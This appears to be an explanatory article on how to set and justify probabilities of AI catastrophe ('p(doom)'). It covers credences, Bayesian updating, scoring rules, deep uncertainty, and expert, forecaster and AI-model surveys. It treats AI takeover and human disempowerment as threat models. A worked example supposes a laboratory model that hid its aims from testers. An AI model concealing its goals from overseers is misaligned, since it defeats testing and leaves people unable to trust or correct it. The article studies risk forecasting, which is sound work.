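# How to set and justify a probability of AI catastrophe under deep uncertainty

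## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

A probability of AI catastrophe expresses how likely someone thinks it is that AI will kill all or much of humanity, or permanently take control of the future from people. Researchers call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". For years they discussed these estimates mostly among themselves, but in September 2026 one became world news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements. By the next day, Coxon's post had over 110 million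 views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The 10% estimate is Hubinger's and covers the decade ending in September 2036. Coxon's warning, as the press quoted it, gave a date but no percentage, and some writers combined the two. The headline of *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributes the number to Coxon and changes the deadline to 2030, although the article itself quotes Hubinger correctly. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's sentence accurately but restates it a few lines later as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

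Even the accurate reports are ambiguous. ">10%" is only a minimum, so a person who privately believed 60% could have written it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept both the minimum and the word "could". Read literally, the headline gives the chance that AI is able to kill everyone. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it *will*, which is how Axios took it.

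### Credence, odds and coherence

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). It cannot be a frequency, because nobody has observed many civilizations building advanced AI and counted how many survived.

A credence can also take the form of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ten percent is odds of 1 to 9, 50% is 1 to 1, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Odds are useful because percentages make differences near 0% and 100% look small. Moving from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, while moving from 45% to 55% multiplies them by only about one and a half, even though it is a larger change in percentage points.

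Credences are coherent when they fit together according to the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, gave the classic argument for coherence, which is that someone with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% probability that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose someone gives 50% to "yes" and 60% to "no", and treats those as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the answer is correct. That person will pay $1.10 for both tickets, but only one will pay out, so they will lose ten cents either way.

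Coherence limits which probabilities of AI catastrophe a person can hold together. Extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2100, so nobody can coherently give the earlier date the higher probability. But coherence doesn't determine where to start, so a person at 0.01% and a person at 99% can both be coherent.

A further rule, named after Thomas Bayes, covers what to do when evidence arrives. In odds form it is one multiplication:

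odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose someone gives AI extinction a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A laboratory then discovers that its newest model hid its aims from testers. This person thinks such a discovery is 60% likely in a world headed for extinction and 20% likely in a world that is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%. A second person starts at 0.1% and accepts the same 60% and 20%. Their odds go from 1 to 999 to 3 to 999, which is about 0.3%. Both people interpreted the evidence the same way, but the gap between them grew in percentage points. A disagreement that persists after new evidence therefore does not prove that either side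 is ignoring the evidence.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Coherent probabilities can still be poor forecasts. The usual way to check is to compare many forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance occurs. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

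A scoring rule grades the forecasts themselves. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squares it. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs, and the forecaster's grade is the average over many questions. The squaring has a purpose. Someone whose real credence is q, and who reports p, expects a score of

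q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p equals q. By the forecaster's own lights, then, exaggeration and false modesty both cost points.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock built a research career on grading experts. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), he dealt with vague forecasts by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

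If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Any score that people see must therefore come from a world in which humanity survived, where a forecast of probability p gets a Brier score of p². Lower scores are better, so the best report under that rule is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. A person who says 0.1% will beat a person who says 10% every time the forecasts can be scored, even in worlds where 10% was the better judgement. Survival by itself is also weak evidence about which forecast was better. It is 90% likely if the risk was 10% and 99.9% likely if the risk was 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9.

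Forecasters can instead predict disasters small enough that people survive to score the forecasts. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of increasing size, starting from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford suggests that the small disasters might tell us something about the large ones. They might, but a forecaster could also be excellent at predicting industrial accidents and hopeless at predicting extinction, and the small cases would not reveal it.

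Requiring a catastrophe to be permanent makes it hard to confirm. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), a study in which worried experts and sceptical forecasters worked through their differences, defines "existential catastrophe" as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition is exact, but nobody would survive to confirm an extinction, and nobody alive today could confirm that a collapse had lasted a million years.

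### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

A probability can express two kinds of uncertainty. Before someone tosses a coin, a 50% probability of heads describes how often such tosses land heads. Once the coin has landed and is hidden under a hand, the outcome is fixed, and the 50% describes only what an onlooker does not know. Statisticians call the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic.

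A p(doom) combines uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from chance, and most of it is probably ignorance. There may already be a definite answer to whether today's training methods, pushed much further, would produce systems with aims hostile to ours, but people don't know it. What a particular government does in a crisis looks more like chance.

The mixture matters because people with very different beliefs can give the same probability. Suppose two people both say 10%. One thinks building AI far more capable than humans has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, however much anyone learns beforehand. The other thinks alignment is either easy, with almost no risk, or so hard that disaster is nearly certain, and gives the hard case 10%. The first person expects to stay at 10% whatever research finds, while the second expects good research to move their estimate close to 0 or 1.

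Readers outside the field tend to interpret a probability of AI catastrophe like the odds of a coin toss. Axios compared Hubinger's remark to a Boeing safety chief announcing a 10% chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, but noted that inside an AI laboratory the same figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because Hubinger has no equivalent of the flight and crash counts that aviation engineers work from.

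In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer with decades of fire records faces risk, while the founder of a firm selling something nobody has sold before faces uncertainty. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes Knight's claim that a measurable uncertainty is in effect no uncertainty at all. Knight used the unmeasurable kind to explain where business profits come from. His distinction concerns the basis for a probability, so the founder can still have a credence about a unique event such as the firm's success.

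*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of how to plan over decades, defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into it, and how to value the outcomes. This is broader than Knight's concept of uncertainty because it includes disagreement, even when each party feels sure, and because the model or the values can be in question as well as the probabilities.

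AI risk meets every condition for deep uncertainty. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. These are rival models, and better data on any single input would not settle which is right. People also disagree about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a future in which people permanently lose any real say over civilization but remain alive and even prosperous. Reasonable people will differ over how much worse extinction is than that.

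### One name for many events

Published values of p(doom) range from near zero to near certainty. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but part arises because people are estimating the probability of different events, by different dates and under different conditions.

"Doom" means extinction to some users and the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control to others, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and observe that avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. The term "x-risk" also varies in meaning. It usually abbreviates "existential risk", which includes permanent ruin short of extinction, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) states in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he uses it only for extinction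 caused by AI.

Lists of famous people's probabilities of AI catastrophe rarely make clear what the numbers mean. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, include one that gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They warn that definitions differ and that many of the estimates have no date. Amodei's estimate shows why this warning matters more than the list. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him on the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", whether through the AI itself or through people, organizations and states. That covers much more than extinction, yet Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists the same 10–25% for him in a table.

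Paul Christiano estimates a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* also lists his estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within those ten years. Of that 20%, 9 percentage points come from causes other than takeover, such as a more destructive war. Any of the three figures could accurately be reported as Christiano's p(doom), but none is a probability of extinction.

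Changing the event and period in a question can shrink a disagreement. The two groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues ended with median probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. They gave 40% and 30% for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being.

Dates matter even when the event stays fixed. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, once offered governments a figure of 10% for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote. It sounds like Hubinger's number. But if the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would come to 19% over twenty. (The risk need not be constant. Someone who expects it to peak when superintelligence arrives, meaning AI far beyond human ability, cannot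 convert one period into another this way.)

The Forecasting Research Institute varied both the date and the condition while holding the event still. Its panel of AI experts estimated the probability that a catastrophe related to AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The medians were:

| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
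| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest entry is 125 times the smallest, and no expert had to change their mind to produce the difference.

The conditions attached to a forecast are easily lost when people quote it. Bensinger and colleagues give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that extinction is the expected outcome *if* researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Christiano's claim in September 2026 that humanity would permanently lose control was also conditional on building superintelligence without more robust alignment. Other figures assume that present policy continues. In a chart in Scribner's article, experts put the probability of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% on the current business path. Someone who expects new laws could accept that figure and still forecast a lower probability overall.

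Hubinger's post gave an unconditional probability. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said the worry was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. This identifies the cause but doesn't make the probability conditional on it. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported a flat 10% "without proper safeguards", which is a considerably weaker claim. If the risk were 10% without safeguards, the overall risk would be lower, because safeguards might arrive and work. Hubinger's figure already allows for that possibility and is still above 10%.

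Multiplying a conditional probability by the probability of its condition gives an overall probability. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within the decade and would be 90% likely to kill everyone, while another thinks it has a 90% chance of arriving and would be 10% likely to kill everyone. If neither sees any other route to extinction by AI, both have a p(doom) of 9%, even though they disagree sharply about how likely superintelligence is to arrive this decade and how dangerous it would be. A newspaper could also present the first person's conditional 90% and the second person's overall 9% as a tenfold disagreement, even though the two agree on the overall risk.

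Some disagreements remain after this sorting. If AI killed everyone within ten years, in at least one five-year period it would have killed more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. So the panel's event is at least as likely as Hubinger's over the same decade, and even more likely by 2050. Yet the median expert gave it only 5% by 2050, even assuming rapid progress, whereas Hubinger gave the narrower and earlier event more than 10%.

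## What do forecasters say, and how accurate have they been?

One researcher's estimate is weak evidence of what informed people generally believe. Since 2022, several teams have asked thousands of AI scientists, forecasters with proven records and, in autumn 2026, AI systems about AI catastrophe. Typical answers range from well under 1% to about 10%. Some of these people also forecast events whose outcomes are now known, so readers can check part of their judgement.

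### What AI researchers answer

The most widely quoted figures come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. In a general question with no deadline, they asked 1,321 of them how likely it is that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

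The other respondents received one of two variants at random. One asked how likely it was that humans' inability to control future AI systems would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the question about AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because any disaster caused by loss of control over AI is also caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable.

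That doubling overstates how much the answers differed. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them give 10% or more. On the general question 47% did so, and on the loss-of-control question 51% did. With groups of this size, chance differences from random assignment would produce a gap like that roughly one time in ten. The last variant added "within the next 100 years" to the general question. The share giving 10% or more fell to 41%, and the median was 5%. That fall is coherent, because adding a time limit can't make an outcome more likely.

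Changing the form of the question had a larger effect. Nearly all the respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst option, "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, averaged 9%. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist, which should if anything have raised the figure above 16.2%. People probably give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% between it and four others.

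Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast of AI progress gave a 50% chance that machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all *occupations* until 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and the researchers do not know why the dates are 69 years apart.

Among the public, the response format can change estimates by more than the range in dispute. In a survey that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. The finding came up in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, where an employee of the institute expected the format to affect experts and practised forecasters less, though nobody had tested this. The odds version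 also seems to have listed examples of very rare events, which may explain part of the difference.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers to an adapted form of the general question from the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40% to 60% band to the 60% to 80% band. These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, picked one of seven bands instead of writing a number, and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without interference. Any of these could account for part of the gap between their answers and the researchers' 5%.

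The AI researchers chose whether to reply, though they were not a self-selected audience in that sense. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that the framing of the questions tilted the results towards alarm. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts, the organization behind the survey, got part of its funding from groups that promote effective altruism, a movement many of whose members give AI risk high priority. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance about the sample but does not address the framing. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 97% of respondents answered some version of one of the two relevant question types and 95% answered some version of the other, so the common objection that the random split left only a handful of people answering about extinction is mistaken.

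AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, when the answers were more than eighteen months old. The median on the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. The median had doubled, but the mean suggests a small increase in researchers' concern. The median is again sensitive to small shifts in the answers around a round number, because 51% of respondents across all three wordings gave at least 10%. About one in ten of the people invited replied. The sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

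### The tournament of 2022

Survey respondents may spend only a minute on a question about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute sought more considered forecasts through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. Most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and a few studied existential risk in general.

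The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. The organizers then merged these into mixed teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

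These were the final medians for events by 2100 (a catastrophe again means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years):

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the two AI rows specialize in AI. Their median of 3% is imprecise because there were few of them. Grace and colleagues, who reprint the extinction figures, give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median. These intervals show how much the median might change with a different sample of participants, not how unsure the participants were about extinction.

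Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format. They described waiting a week or more for replies in comment threads, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and reading notes that others had written in a hurry. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But the format can't fully explain why so few people changed their minds, since Rosenberg and colleagues later gave worried and sceptical forecasters a better chance to persuade each other, and neither side moved far.

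Part of the gap may come from who the experts were. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to study it and to join a tournament about it. That doesn't make them wrong, but it means the median expert forecast here doesn't come from a neutral sample of people who know about AI.

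Participants who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war. Evidence about language models has little bearing on the risk of nuclear war, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how fragile participants think the world is in general. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

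### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The organizers mixed dozens of short-range questions with the long-range ones to see later whether people who were right about the near future had distinctive long-range views. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results.

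Both groups had greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Four of the questions were about tests of AI ability, and the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
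| Scores reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each row is evidence that the experts had the better picture of AI, favouring them by a factor of between two and four. The four rows are far from independent, because they all reflect the same surprise that language models improved faster than people expected in 2022. Their combined weight is therefore closer to that of one row than to the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying the factors would give.

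The experts' willingness to expect rapid change made them less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Green hydrogen sold for $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were less wrong about AI, however, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

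Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict both well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. It did slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

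The most important result for p(doom) is that the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations all close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

In this tournament, the superforecasters' record was no better than the experts', and good forecasters in either group did not lean toward any particular view about extinction. This weakens the popular argument that 0.38% deserves more trust than 3% because superforecasters have better records. The argument for trusting the experts about the danger because they foresaw more of the AI progress is only a little stronger, because someone can foresee that a machine will win a gold medal in mathematics without knowing whether a much more capable machine would do as people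 ask.

Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions. The participants were all fairly good forecasters, and when skill varies little within a group, any link between skill and opinion is hard to detect. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of a person's skill. But if the worried and the unworried have similar scores, weighting people by their scores would barely change the overall estimate, and anyone who wants to side with one camp needs some other reason, such as the quality of its arguments. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and they will test forecasts over eight years, compared with about three for the present ones.

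### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. It includes 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. The conditional medians in the previous section come from the panel's forecasts of May and June 2026, in which the median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Progress counts as rapid if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and as slow if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers.

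In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, without any condition on progress. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100. The difference may reflect who was asked, since the panel draws on a much broader group, while the tournament's experts had volunteered for a long contest about existential risk. It would be surprising if experts had become less worried after four years of faster progress than expected.

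In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress increases the danger because it gives laws and institutions less time to adapt. They disagreed about how bad things could get before that adaptation began. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action long before a tenth of humanity had died.

The panel's experts and superforecasters do expect smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

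Another large group of experts sounds far more alarmed about the near term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds in late 2025. They judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 each have a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85%, but they overlap heavily. Some of them, such as inequality and environmental harm, also build up gradually, whereas the panel discussed above was asked about an event. Even so, the two groups would probably still disagree if asked the same question, because the panel's experts put the chance of a smaller event by 2031 at no more than one in four.

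The panel's early results also contained an error. In 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of the slow one. Readers found that the experts had actually been asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected the report in November 2025. The experts had forecast vote shares, which can't be converted directly into probabilities. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, might give the candidate a 90% chance of winning. The 23% figure therefore can't be used as the weight on the rapid scenario when combining the panel's conditional estimates into an overall one.

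### Mathematics arrives early

The panel's first few months of forecasts about AI's progress in mathematics quickly became outdated. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) points to an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the set. OpenAI published the solution in September 2026.

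A 60% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The forecast did worse on timing. Spread evenly over the years from 2025 to 2040, a 60% chance implies only about 7% by September 2026, and most people would have put even less on the first year or two. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most of the others, had given 7% by the end of 2027. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, their median date for a feat of this kind was about 2054.

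The outcome does favour some panel members over others. The most optimistic quarter of the experts had given at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter at most 30%, so the solution was at least 2.7 times as likely on the optimists' view as on the pessimists'. That makes it about as strong a piece of evidence as the hypothetical discovery in the previous section, which moved a person from 10% to 25%. But it is direct evidence only about how fast AI is improving, not about whether fast improvement ends badly.

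Todd finds the same pattern across a range of forecasts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The score in September 2026 was 94%. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

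However, most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. So people have so far underestimated what AI systems can do but judged fairly well how quickly the rest of the world changes, which gives some support to both worried and sceptical views.

### What AI systems say about themselves

On November 6, 2026, Kauk put Grace and colleagues' general question, word for word, to language models from 33 developers. Across the 241 models in the final analysis, the median probability was 10.0%, the mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers had varied five times as much. Nearly nine in ten of the models' answers listed loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

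Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, so they should not be treated as 241 separate pieces of evidence for 10%. The models learned from much the same text, which includes surveys of human experts and very possibly this question with its published answers. Developers then train the models further in how to respond to sensitive topics. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

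A standard formula shows how little such a crowd can be worth. If the errors of *n* equally good estimates all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. Nobody can measure the true correlation here, because nobody knows the right answer, but shared training makes a high value plausible. Agreement produced in this way can also mislead. A person who asks five chatbots about extinction will hear something close to 10% from most of them, and may think that experts have settled a question on which they are scattered from 0% to 70%.

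More expensive models gave higher probabilities, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as models repeating what people have written. Price is a rough guide to ability, so perhaps more capable models identify more reasons for concern, or perhaps they have absorbed more of what worried people write. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their best estimates, although it raised the upper end of their ranges.

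The Forecasting Research Institute uses AI systems more deliberately in its Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard that it launched in September 2026. Four leading models each search the web, read what they find and submit probabilities with reasons, and the dashboard shows the median. The Forecasting Research Institute set the first results, from September 10, beside those of its human experts:

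| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: expert panel | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI: AI models | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause: expert panel | 4.2% | 10% |
| From any cause: AI models | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%, close to the experts' 0.3%, but over longer periods the models' figures were two or three times as high as the experts'. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks later, Harford gave the dashboard's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. The institute reruns the forecasts every week, so the fall could reflect new information or noise.

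The dashboard's models are no more independent of human opinion than Kauk's, because they too were trained on human writing, and they can look up the latest expert forecasts while they work. The institute argues that they deserve to be taken seriously because of their record. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But such a test can only score questions that resolve soon, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions like those had no clear relationship to their views on extinction.

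## Can a probability for an unprecedented event be justified?

Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton may be right on both counts, but then it is unclear why 10% is more reasonable than 1% or 50%. Forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no connection with their views on extinction, so track records don't settle the matter.

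In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can justify any particular number well enough for governments to rely on it. They republished the essay in autumn 2026 with a new preface, in which they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

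They count only three ways a forecaster can persuade a sceptic: citing past cases, calculating from a trusted theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to forecast. No country had ever left the euro when people began forecasting a Greek exit, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could classify it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much less like any past event. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none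 of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often larger ones should occur. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain's, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and the estimate doesn't address whether people would stay in control.

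Extrapolating too far can give a misleading probability even when data is plentiful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a curve that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to estimate the chance that terrorism causes human extinction in the next 50 years. The result was 3 in a billion, which titotal advises against taking seriously. The trend holds across a thousandfold range of death tolls, but the estimate assumes that it also holds for death tolls up to ten million times larger. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller. Researchers can't fit a similar curve for AI because it has killed too few people.

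The only basis left is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an intuition without past cases or a theory behind it is only a guess, and that stating it as a probability lets forecasters avoid explaining themselves. They point out that these guesses vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The forecasters' written reasons did not rest on quantitative models, and Narayanan and Kapoor found them much like other people's speculation about superintelligence.

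### Can a track record vouch for the number?

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a forecast but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody should believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings.

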